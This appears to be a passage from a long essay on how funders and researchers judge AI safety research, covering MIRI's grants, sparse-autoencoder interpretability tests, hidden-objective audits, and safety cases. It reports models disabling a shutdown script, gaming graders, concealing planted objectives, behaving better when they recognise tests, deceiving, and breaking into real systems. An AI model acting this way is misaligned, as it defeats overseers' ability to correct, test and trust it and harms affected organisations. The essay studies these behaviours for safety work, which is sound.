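A few months later, and sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was nearly as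 excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an exceptional endorsement. It was still sceptical, on balance, because of its advisors' opinions.

One good review can be informative even after more than a dozen mostly poor ones, if poor reviews are common whatever the quality of the work. In the invented example, a reviewer is impressed 20% of the time when a group has made progress and 10% of the time when it hasn't. One good review therefore raises the estimated chance of progress from 50% to 67%, while a poor one lowers it by only three points. The new reviewer had also read a stronger result than the papers that the external reviewers saw in 2016, so the reviews did not necessarily conflict.

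The weight a favourable review deserves also depends on how many people the funder asked. The table uses the same invented figures, on the assumption that researchers form their opinions independently.

| What the funder learns | Estimated chance of progress, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| It asked one researcher, who was unimpressed | 47% |
| It asked one researcher, who was impressed | 67% |
| It asked ten researchers, and at least one was impressed | 58% |
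| It asked ten researchers, and exactly one was impressed | 41% |

The last result holds even though an excellent researcher admired the work, because among ten researchers one would expect two admirers if the group had made progress and one if it hadn't. Open Philanthropy did not report how many researchers of similar standing had looked at logical induction and not been excited, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies. It did not publish the review either, and later told a reader who asked that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. The public could therefore read almost none of the new evidence behind the $3.75 million grant, though it could read most of the evidence behind the $500,000 one.

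Open Philanthropy claimed only that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can be enough for a funder looking for rare successes. If the chance of a great success rises from 2% to 4%, the expected benefit doubles, even though the research is still very likely to fail. Reviewers' golden tickets rest on similar reasoning.

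A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable than the first. He lost, and the winner had him send the money to MIRI.

### What became of MIRI's research

The 2017 grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on any of its work. That year MIRI had started a separate, mostly secret research push that needed more engineers. In December 2020 it announced that this push had "largely failed", because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

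This failure is weak evidence about the 2016 verdict, because the reviewers had not seen the new research and MIRI's agent foundations team continued its own work. It is more relevant to the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund MIRI's growth because one researcher admired logical induction, but much of that growth went into other work.

Open Philanthropy continued to support MIRI, and in 2020 it recommended about $7.7 million over two years. By then it relied on people who knew the organisation instead of detailed reviews of its papers, and it set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

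In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It had decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and to press for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Later that year it disbanded its agent foundations team.

Admirers of the team's work value it mainly for clarifying confused questions. In 2018 Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski described the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Many alignment researchers still use their account to explain why the standard theory of rational choice does not fit a real machine. MIRI's decision theory also gained some academic recognition in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on it by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein.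 Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers study how to estimate mathematical quantities without proving them, and hope to apply the answer to neural networks. MIRI was working on a similar problem in 2016.

Critics doubt that intelligence has the kind of theory that MIRI was looking for. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like an animal's fitness, which depends on many details of its body and surroundings, than like momentum, which has an exact definition that works everywhere. The evidence from large language models so far favors his view, since engineers improve them mostly by training and experiment. No laboratory has publicly reported using logical induction to make a language model safer.

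### The 2016 verdict ten years later

The advisors' doubts about relevance have held up fairly well. They thought agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Halfway through that period, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, and their developers mainly use safety methods closer to those the advisors preferred.

The theory may still have value. Some of the undirected science in Project Hindsight took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, and ten years is a short time for foundational mathematics. MIRI ended its team because it had lost hope that any technical approach would succeed in time, including the advisors', and not because it had decided the advisors were right. But Open Philanthropy was paying to reduce a particular danger, and even good mathematics would not do that if it arrived too late.

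The verdict on progress looks somewhat worse in hindsight. One external reviewer did not believe that the methods in "Asymptotic Convergence" would lead to significant future work. But according to MIRI, that paper and "Inductive Coherence" led directly to logical induction, which MIRI announced within days of the grant. The result supports MIRI's claim that reviewers could not see what the earlier papers would lead to. It is weaker evidence that MIRI was making progress on safety, because the enthusiastic reviewer's reasons are still private and most of the later work that draws on logical induction is also theoretical.

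Nobody can say what MIRI would have achieved with $1.5 million a year from 2016. It received nearly that much a year from 2017, and its main new effort failed, so Open Philanthropy's earlier caution probably did little harm. Open Philanthropy could not determine the value of MIRI's research, and $500,000 was a reasonable grant given what it knew. Firmer evidence would have required something a non-specialist could see working, such as a method that found or fixed a fault in an existing AI system, but Soares had told the reviewers that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms".

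## Interpretability research judged by practical tasks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can produce that kind of evidence more easily than MIRI could. They try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Because the networks they study already exist, they can check whether an explanation helps predict or change what a network does. Much of the early research had other aims. Christopher Olah, one of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers, did much to start the field. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his team's work as creating a foundation for uses he hoped would become possible later. Hundreds of people now work on interpretability, and they disagree about whether to judge it by what they understand or by what they can do.

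### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the argument has been about one method, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, uses 3,584 numbers. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers and stores them as overlapping patterns.

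Suppose a model represents three concepts with only two numbers. It adds (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "question" and (−1, −1) for "French". The activations (2, 1) could mean two parts dog and one part question. They could also mean three parts dog, two parts question and one part French, because (3, 0) + (0, 2) + (−1, −1) is also (2, 1). A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few concepts, so it gives the first reading.

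Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from a huge amount of text, without specifying which patterns it should find. It learns a set of patterns, which may contain 131,000, and rebuilds each list of activations by adding some of them together. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many patterns at once. These learned patterns are called features, and only a few are active on any piece of text.

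The features have no labels at first. To label one, researchers collect passages that activate it and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They then give a model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be on each. The better the predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

### Why a list of features is hard to judge

An outsider can read the labels on a network's features, which makes the network look understandable, but cannot easily tell whether the network uses the concepts those labels name. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, and they are unsure whether such concepts exist.

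Average scores can also be misleading. Smith's team imagines an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while the rest copy the activations. If 3,584 of 131,000 features did the copying, the other 97% would have excellent labels, so the average score would be high even though the autoencoder had explained almost nothing. The team recommends giving more weight to features that are active often.

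Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers can test autoencoders on artificial data made with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports such a test of four leading designs. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Language models may differ from artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

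*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, by Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, gives an older example of a convincing illusion. Researchers used saliency maps to show which parts of a picture a network had relied on, and the maps seemed to pick out sensible things such as a bird's eye and beak. In 2018 a team applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as good. The technique was probably doing little more than detecting edges.

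Marks wants researchers to test their insights on a task whose goal does not mention interpretability, and to beat the best other method that has the same information. Insights that are illusory, or true but trivial, should fail this test. His own research shows how hard it is to pass. He used interpretability to stop a program from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies, but later learned that deleting the gendered words worked about as well.

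### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published a test of this kind. They chose a task that AI companies care about, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others. Some of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training, because a detector that recognises only those it was trained on is of little use.

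The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples and gives no explanation. The other detectors used one or more of the autoencoder's features. The team expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

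Given one harmful and one harmless prompt of unfamiliar kinds, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Detectors with a single feature could not fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given only the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

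The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. It could separate them because the harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe as well.

Simpler methods could probably have found the flaw too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar insights from simple methods, such as looking at the text that most strongly activates a linear probe. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results for autoencoders, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a good alternative. Two of the five researchers also belong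 to the DeepMind team, so this was not a fully independent check, but they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

Smith's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep the method as a tool. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them. They also considered other researchers' failures to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and reasoned that uses for a major advance should be easier to find.

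The comparison was fair but narrow. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples of its target, while the autoencoder learned its features without them. In hindsight, Smith's team is unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the method is better for discovering concepts nobody had thought of than for acting on known ones. A detection task with labelled examples cannot test how well the method discovers such concepts.

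### The case for proxy tasks

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They want researchers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress on that problem. For example, to prepare for models that behave well only when they recognise a test, researchers could try to suppress that recognition in a current model.

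Their main evidence is their own experience. In 2024 they spent much of their time making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but they could not say what a smaller error was good for. They think they learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts. They now advise researchers who are following their curiosity to stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that could test whether they have found anything. This approach is close to Stokes's use-inspired basic research, but it adds a deadline.

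Nanda's team also tells researchers to try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team explained this by reading the model's written reasoning, without having to look inside the network. The model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

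Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose a similar standard, that an insight should let people outside interpretability research make a concrete decision. Both standards help outsiders because a funder who cannot evaluate a feature can still compare two detection rates.

One objection is that the greatest discoveries may come from research with no task in view. Nanda's team replies, "We think this might be true!" and wants some of the field to keep working that way. But the team argues that researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, which is a claim about where the next researcher should go. It concedes that it is hard to tell how many people are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda has become pessimistic about that goal, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that he considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead.

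### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later with a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again. The repair may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. Advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so he wants researchers to understand their methods well enough to know when those methods will stop working.

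Gao proposes measuring progress by replacing a model's real activations with those predicted from its labels and seeing how much worse the model performs. In a similar test for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

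There has been progress on the weaker measures. In 2022, researchers described a circuit for one simple language task. It had over two dozen components with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model.

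One reader objected that a large model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Somebody would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network to be certain of even one answer about it. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the benefits would justify the attempt. His measures can show whether explanations are getting more accurate, but an outsider still has to trust his judgment that accurate explanations of small models will lead to safer large ones.

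Richard Ngo criticised Nanda's approach on similar grounds to Gao's, even though he had doubted that intelligence has an exact theory. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world. Ngo thinks that demanding results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries, and that interpretability and agent foundations are almost the only parts of AI safety research that seem robustly good. His examples suffer from survivorship bias, though, because we remember Newton's mechanics and mostly forget his alchemy, which he pursued with at least as much curiosity.

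The same problem affects lists of interpretability's practical successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, mentions a 2013 method for seeing what image classifiers respond to, which helped its inventors build a better classifier, and a discovery about language models that led to improved network designs. These examples disprove the claim that research on model internals has produced nothing, but they do not show how often such research leads to improvements, or whether these improvements would have come anyway.

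### The search for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a more direct test. They had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models. The training included invented documents claiming, for instance, that the scoring programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned not to reveal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed.

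Sparse autoencoders helped some of the successful teams, but the exercise does not show that they were necessary, because the fourth team had neither the model's internals nor its training data. Google DeepMind praises the exercise but notes that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Searching text by its meaning takes fewer resources than using sparse autoencoders, but it would not help if the training data contained no such clues.

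In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately and on a much larger scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 per model.

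| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools need no understanding of the network. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best prompting tool reached 86.6%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. The result is more credible because several members of the team work on interpretability at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want their own methods to do badly.

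The figures also depend on how well the investigator used its tools. Sheshadri's team found that a tool could produce good evidence about the hidden behaviour without helping the investigator identify it, sometimes because the investigator could not tell the evidence from noise. A human specialist might have learned more from the autoencoders.

How researchers plant a fault also affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model stated its planted bias, the more often an investigator without access to its internals found it (correlation 0.79). Prompting therefore has an advantage in any test whose models tend to state their faults. A model that had developed a harmful aim by itself might state it much less often.

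### Looking inside released models

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, it ran into a problem that nobody had planted. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's standard tests had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model worked, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

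Here, work on a model's internals revealed something that ordinary tests had missed. Writing more realistic tests would have been difficult, because the model could recognise text that an AI had written. But the team found the pattern with a very simple method, comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Part of the 8% could also be a side effect of the subtraction if the pattern included something about misbehaviour itself, although Nanda's team doubts this.

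By 2026 such analyses were a regular part of Anthropic's safety assessments. The contents list of its April report on Claude Mythos Preview includes what Anthropic calls large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary, explains that Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder whose features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, another part of the same summary, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, the activations suggested that the model was treating the situation as a possible test. Occasionally they also suggested that it was working out how a grader would score its answer, although its written reasoning didn't mention this.

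Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed this. A linear probe might have detected the signs that the model recognized a test just as well, since Anthropic already knew to look for them after Sonnet 4.5. The hidden reasoning about graders better illustrates what Peng's team thinks autoencoders are good for, because fewer people would have thought to train a probe for it.

The value of these findings depends on whether the labels are right. A feature called "strategic manipulation" may also respond to stories about spies. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability evidence indicated the model was aware they were transgressive. That is a strong claim to base on labelled activations, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic does not release the model. Outsiders can more easily assess experiments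 that change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, the model deceived people more often, and a reader can see why that matters without trusting a label.

### What a practical test can miss

Practical tests are biased against interpretability, and the bias is hard to remove. Scoring a test requires knowing the right answer, and people usually know it because the problem shows in the model's behaviour or because they planted it. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that ordinary machine-learning methods deal better with problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. Interpretability is therefore most likely to lose on the tests that are easiest to score. It would be most valuable for a model with a problem so well hidden that nobody knows the answer, but nobody can score a test on such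 a model.

Even a well-designed test will reject some research that needs more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 projects will eventually prove valuable. Within two years, four of those 10 pass a practical test and the other six fail. Nine of the remaining 90 also pass, some by luck and some because the researchers fitted their method to the test.

| Result after two years | Projects | Eventually valuable | Share |
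|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Failed | 87 | 6 | 7% |

Passing the test raises a project's chance of being valuable from 10% to 30%, while failing lowers it only to 7%. A funder with money for 13 projects should probably follow the test, but one with money for 50 should also fund some projects that fail, because most of the valuable projects fail it.

The nine false successes are a problem too. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a set of such cases and still miss every competent liar. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real problem, and to change the task when it does. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell whether the researchers have done this.

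The pragmatists would have to reconsider if researchers used a method from open-ended research to find a dangerous behaviour in a real model after well-funded attempts with prompting, probes and searches of the training data had failed. Their position would also be weaker if their simple methods stopped working on a new generation of models and somebody with a fuller explanation had predicted the failure.

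Gao's side would have a weaker case if its explanations kept improving for years but applied only to small models that researchers had trained to be simple. Its case would be weaker still if accurate explanations of large models gave investigators no advantage in a blind search for hidden behaviour. Finding out whether either happens requires funding several more years of the research that Nanda's team thinks is over-represented.

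## Where AI safety research resembles basic science and where it does not

Ngo compared interpretability and agent foundations with the work of Newton and Darwin, defending them much as Polanyi had defended physics. The comparison appeals to funders because basic science has often proved useful after outsiders doubted it. But that record is a guide to AI safety research only if AI safety research shares the features that made basic science useful.

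### The case for the comparison

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* separates a paper's scientific impact (how much other good research it makes possible) from its practical impact on everyone else. Both are hard to judge in any field. Experienced researchers can guess at a paper's scientific value, but the only reliable test is to wait and see what comes of it. Practical uses also usually take a long time to appear, and may then disappoint.

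According to the essay, safety papers are harder to judge than other papers only at the last step. Reviewers can check whether a result is correct, estimate how much further work it will lead to, and see whether a tool works under its subfield's assumptions. The last step is to judge whether those assumptions are right and whether the work will help make AI safe when it is far more capable than people. For example, one paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, started a subfield. It clearly influenced researchers, but nobody knows whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

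This is a fair account of the early steps, but the essay is about whether AI companies could train AI systems to do safety research, which is a narrower question than whether to fund the research. Training needs quick feedback, so a company cannot wait to learn whether an idea cures Alzheimer's disease or makes superhuman AI safe. Slow feedback is still useful to funders because it can correct a field's mistakes. If medical researchers follow a wrong theory of Alzheimer's, somebody eventually runs a trial and the patients do not improve. But safety researchers who share a wrong assumption about advanced AI could keep building on one another's papers until such a system exists.

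### Karnofsky's four problems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained in 2022 why the last step is so hard. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers can crash a test car, learn roughly what would happen on the road, and recall the model if they missed something. He described four reasons why a good test result might mislead people about AI:

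- The Lance Armstrong problem: a system may behave well or may only be good at hiding bad behaviour. Armstrong, a champion cyclist, looked unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation.
- The King Lear problem: a system may behave well while people are in control and change once it has power over them, as Lear's elder daughters did when he gave them his kingdom.
- The lab mice problem: current systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers most need to study, much as mice are an imperfect guide to human patients.
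- The first contact problem: nobody has any experience of a system far more capable than people, so methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on it.

The "lab mice problem" is that researchers must test safety on models that lack some of the abilities that could make future models dangerous. It has become less serious since 2022, because models now recognise tests and can learn to conceal an objective, and researchers can study both. But this has worsened the "Lance Armstrong problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is safe or just good at hiding bad behaviour, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

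Better tests help least with the King Lear problem, which is that an AI system may behave well while people control it and differently once they no longer do. Volkswagen programmed cars to clean their exhaust fully only during laboratory tests, and independent researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real chance to overpower people and see whether it took it, which nobody could responsibly do.

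### What experiments and proofs can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
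| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety plan must cover |

Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science and expects people to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. Alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can examine any part of a model and repeat an experiment within hours, while access to a living brain is limited. Conceptual research worries him more, because philosophers, political thinkers and people who study the future have a poor record of settling their disagreements.

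The categories depend on what checks are available, not on how abstract or original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it was not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith counts MIRI's logical induction as conceptual research, even though its theorems have proofs. Work can also change category: arguments about whether an AI system would deceive its developers were purely conceptual until somebody had a model capable of attempting it.

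Carlsmith assumes that making superintelligent AI safe will take a good deal more conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can first build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts, mostly by doing more experiments. Those systems could then help with the conceptual research.

He also suggests experiments on judgement. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the system's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. A method that passed such tests would also be valuable outside AI safety, for example to a foundation that has to judge an algebra proposal it cannot follow.

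AI safety research resembles basic science fairly closely when experiments can check it, and much less closely when it is conceptual. Other differences concern the circumstances in which people do the research.

### A possible deadline

Safety researchers may not have another thirty years to solve a problem, as mathematicians usually do. Project Hindsight and TRACES suggested delays of about nine years before directed research became useful, and 20 or more for undirected research. With those delays, research that starts now would be useful in about 2035 if it were directed at a known problem, and in 2046 or later if not.

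Forecasts of advanced AI fall on both sides of these dates. Lermen (2026) cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI systems will be doing AI research without people by the end of that year. Both men work for companies that gain from such expectations. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. Among respondents asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The survey is three years old, so its dates may be too late, but a 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that the respondents had no firm basis for either.

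If Clark is right, undirected research that starts now and takes as long as it has in the past will probably come too late. If the deadline has an even chance of falling after 2047, research that takes 20 years has about an even chance of finishing in time. A funder who is unsure of the deadline should therefore favour quicker work but still fund some slower work.

Past delays are also a poor guide to future ones when somebody badly wants the result. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. AI research moves quickly too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But this speed comes mainly from fast experiments, which are much less help to a theorist trying to work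 out what to define.

### No safe trial of the final application

Chemists can test a new drug on a few volunteers before a million people take it. Carlsmith points out that even in AI, researchers can recover from most mistakes. If an idea for making a model more capable is flawed, they waste a training run and try again. But a flawed argument that a very powerful system is safe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

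Defenders of the comparison can reply that other engineers also manage without a full trial. Nuclear engineers estimate how bad a reactor meltdown in a city would be by testing parts, studying small accidents and calculating the rest. AI developers may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems in the same way.

Recent experience gives some support to both sides. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviour. As the defenders would hope, the company learned from a failure that people could recover from. But it learned only after the failure, and a more capable system might do far more damage the first time.

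### Results that also speed up AI

Like physicists whose discoveries were used in weapons, AI safety researchers cannot stop others from misusing their results. Their case is unusual because a successful result can make the dangerous technology itself easier to sell. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train AI systems on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. They hoped it would help systems pursue goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used the technique to turn language models into popular chatbots.

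Safety research could even raise the total risk. For example, a company might release a system only if it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at below 1%. If the true chance is 10% and the company's estimate is 3%, it withholds the system. If a new safety method then lowers the true chance to 4% and the company's estimate to 0.5%, the company releases the system and exposes the public to a 4% risk that it did not face before.

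If the company would have released the system anyway, the same method would have cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The method's value therefore depends on how its users behave, which a reviewer cannot learn from the paper. Theoretical work is less likely to speed up products, since companies can rarely use it soon. For the same reason, they have little incentive to pay for it, so by Arrow's argument it is a natural choice for a charity to fund. But theory that doesn't help companies build products may not improve safety either.

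Carlsmith sees an advantage in the overlap because companies have commercial reasons to solve some of the same evaluation problems. They want AI systems that can do reliable work in biology, business and other areas where good work is also hard to recognise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Polanyi wanted scientists to judge one another without outside direction, but much AI safety research takes place inside the companies whose products it assesses. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed researchers' papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher also said that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms. These are anonymous accounts of one company,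 but researchers at any firm that reviews publications this way would have similar reasons for caution.

AI companies test their own products, as drug companies do. But regulators can demand a drug company's data, and other scientists can repeat a trial if they have the drug and enough money. Outsiders often cannot repeat an AI company's tests because the company does not share the model's internals. CERN's physicists also judge their own laboratory's work, but no company's sales depend on what they find.

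Some of the companies' own publications weaken the suspicion. Anthropic's admission about its audits was unflattering, and members of its interpretability team helped show that their methods did badly at finding hidden behaviours. But readers cannot tell how many unwelcome results were never published, so survivorship bias is a problem here too.

Nonprofits provide a partial check, though many share a funder. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Many researchers at companies, nonprofits and funders know one another well. Transformer's sources thought people mostly handled these ties in good faith, but honest friends can still share a mistaken assumption.

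### Work published outside peer review

Many safety researchers publish on preprint servers, company blogs or the online forum LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they did not use the usual conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

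Peer review in machine learning is also slow and erratic. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe how the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Out of 1,000 papers, each would accept 250 and they would disagree on 250, so the other committee would reject 125 of the 250 papers that each accepted.

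So researchers who avoid these conferences lose little reliable quality control. The greater loss is that people from neighbouring fields may never read their work. Transformer reports that some language researchers are frustrated because newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods, which a conference reviewer might have noticed. Forum comments arrive within hours and can be very good, but they come mostly from readers who already share the writer's concerns. Funders could reduce the problem without waiting for journals by paying specialists from other fields to criticise important work, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's papers.

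### Research directed by safety cases

Some safety researchers want to choose basic research by asking what a safety case would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, expects designers of new reactors to show that the estimated chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor.

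For example, suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 50 years, the backup fails one time in 100 when needed, and the emergency supply fails one time in 10. The chance that all three fail in a given year is 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 50,000. Engineers can defend the individual figures by testing pumps. They can also check whether one event, such as a flood, could disable all three, in which case multiplying the chances would be wrong.

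Nobody can yet make an argument like this for a very capable AI system. A developer might train the system to refuse harmful requests and add a second system to monitor it, but a deceptive system might defeat both safeguards at once. Supporters of the proposal would turn this problem into a research question, such as how to tell when two safeguards will fail together. Theorists would then know what their results were for, and regulators would learn which claims they could rely on. This is close to Stokes's use-inspired basic research.

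The drawback is that people may misjudge early on what a safety case will need. A safety case built in 2016 around MIRI's example of a program that checks its own successor would have led theorists to study the logic of self-reference. But the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks that developers train without proving anything about them. Supporters cite the physicists and engineers who worked together on radio transmitters during the Second World War, but those teams could switch on a transmitter and see whether it worked.

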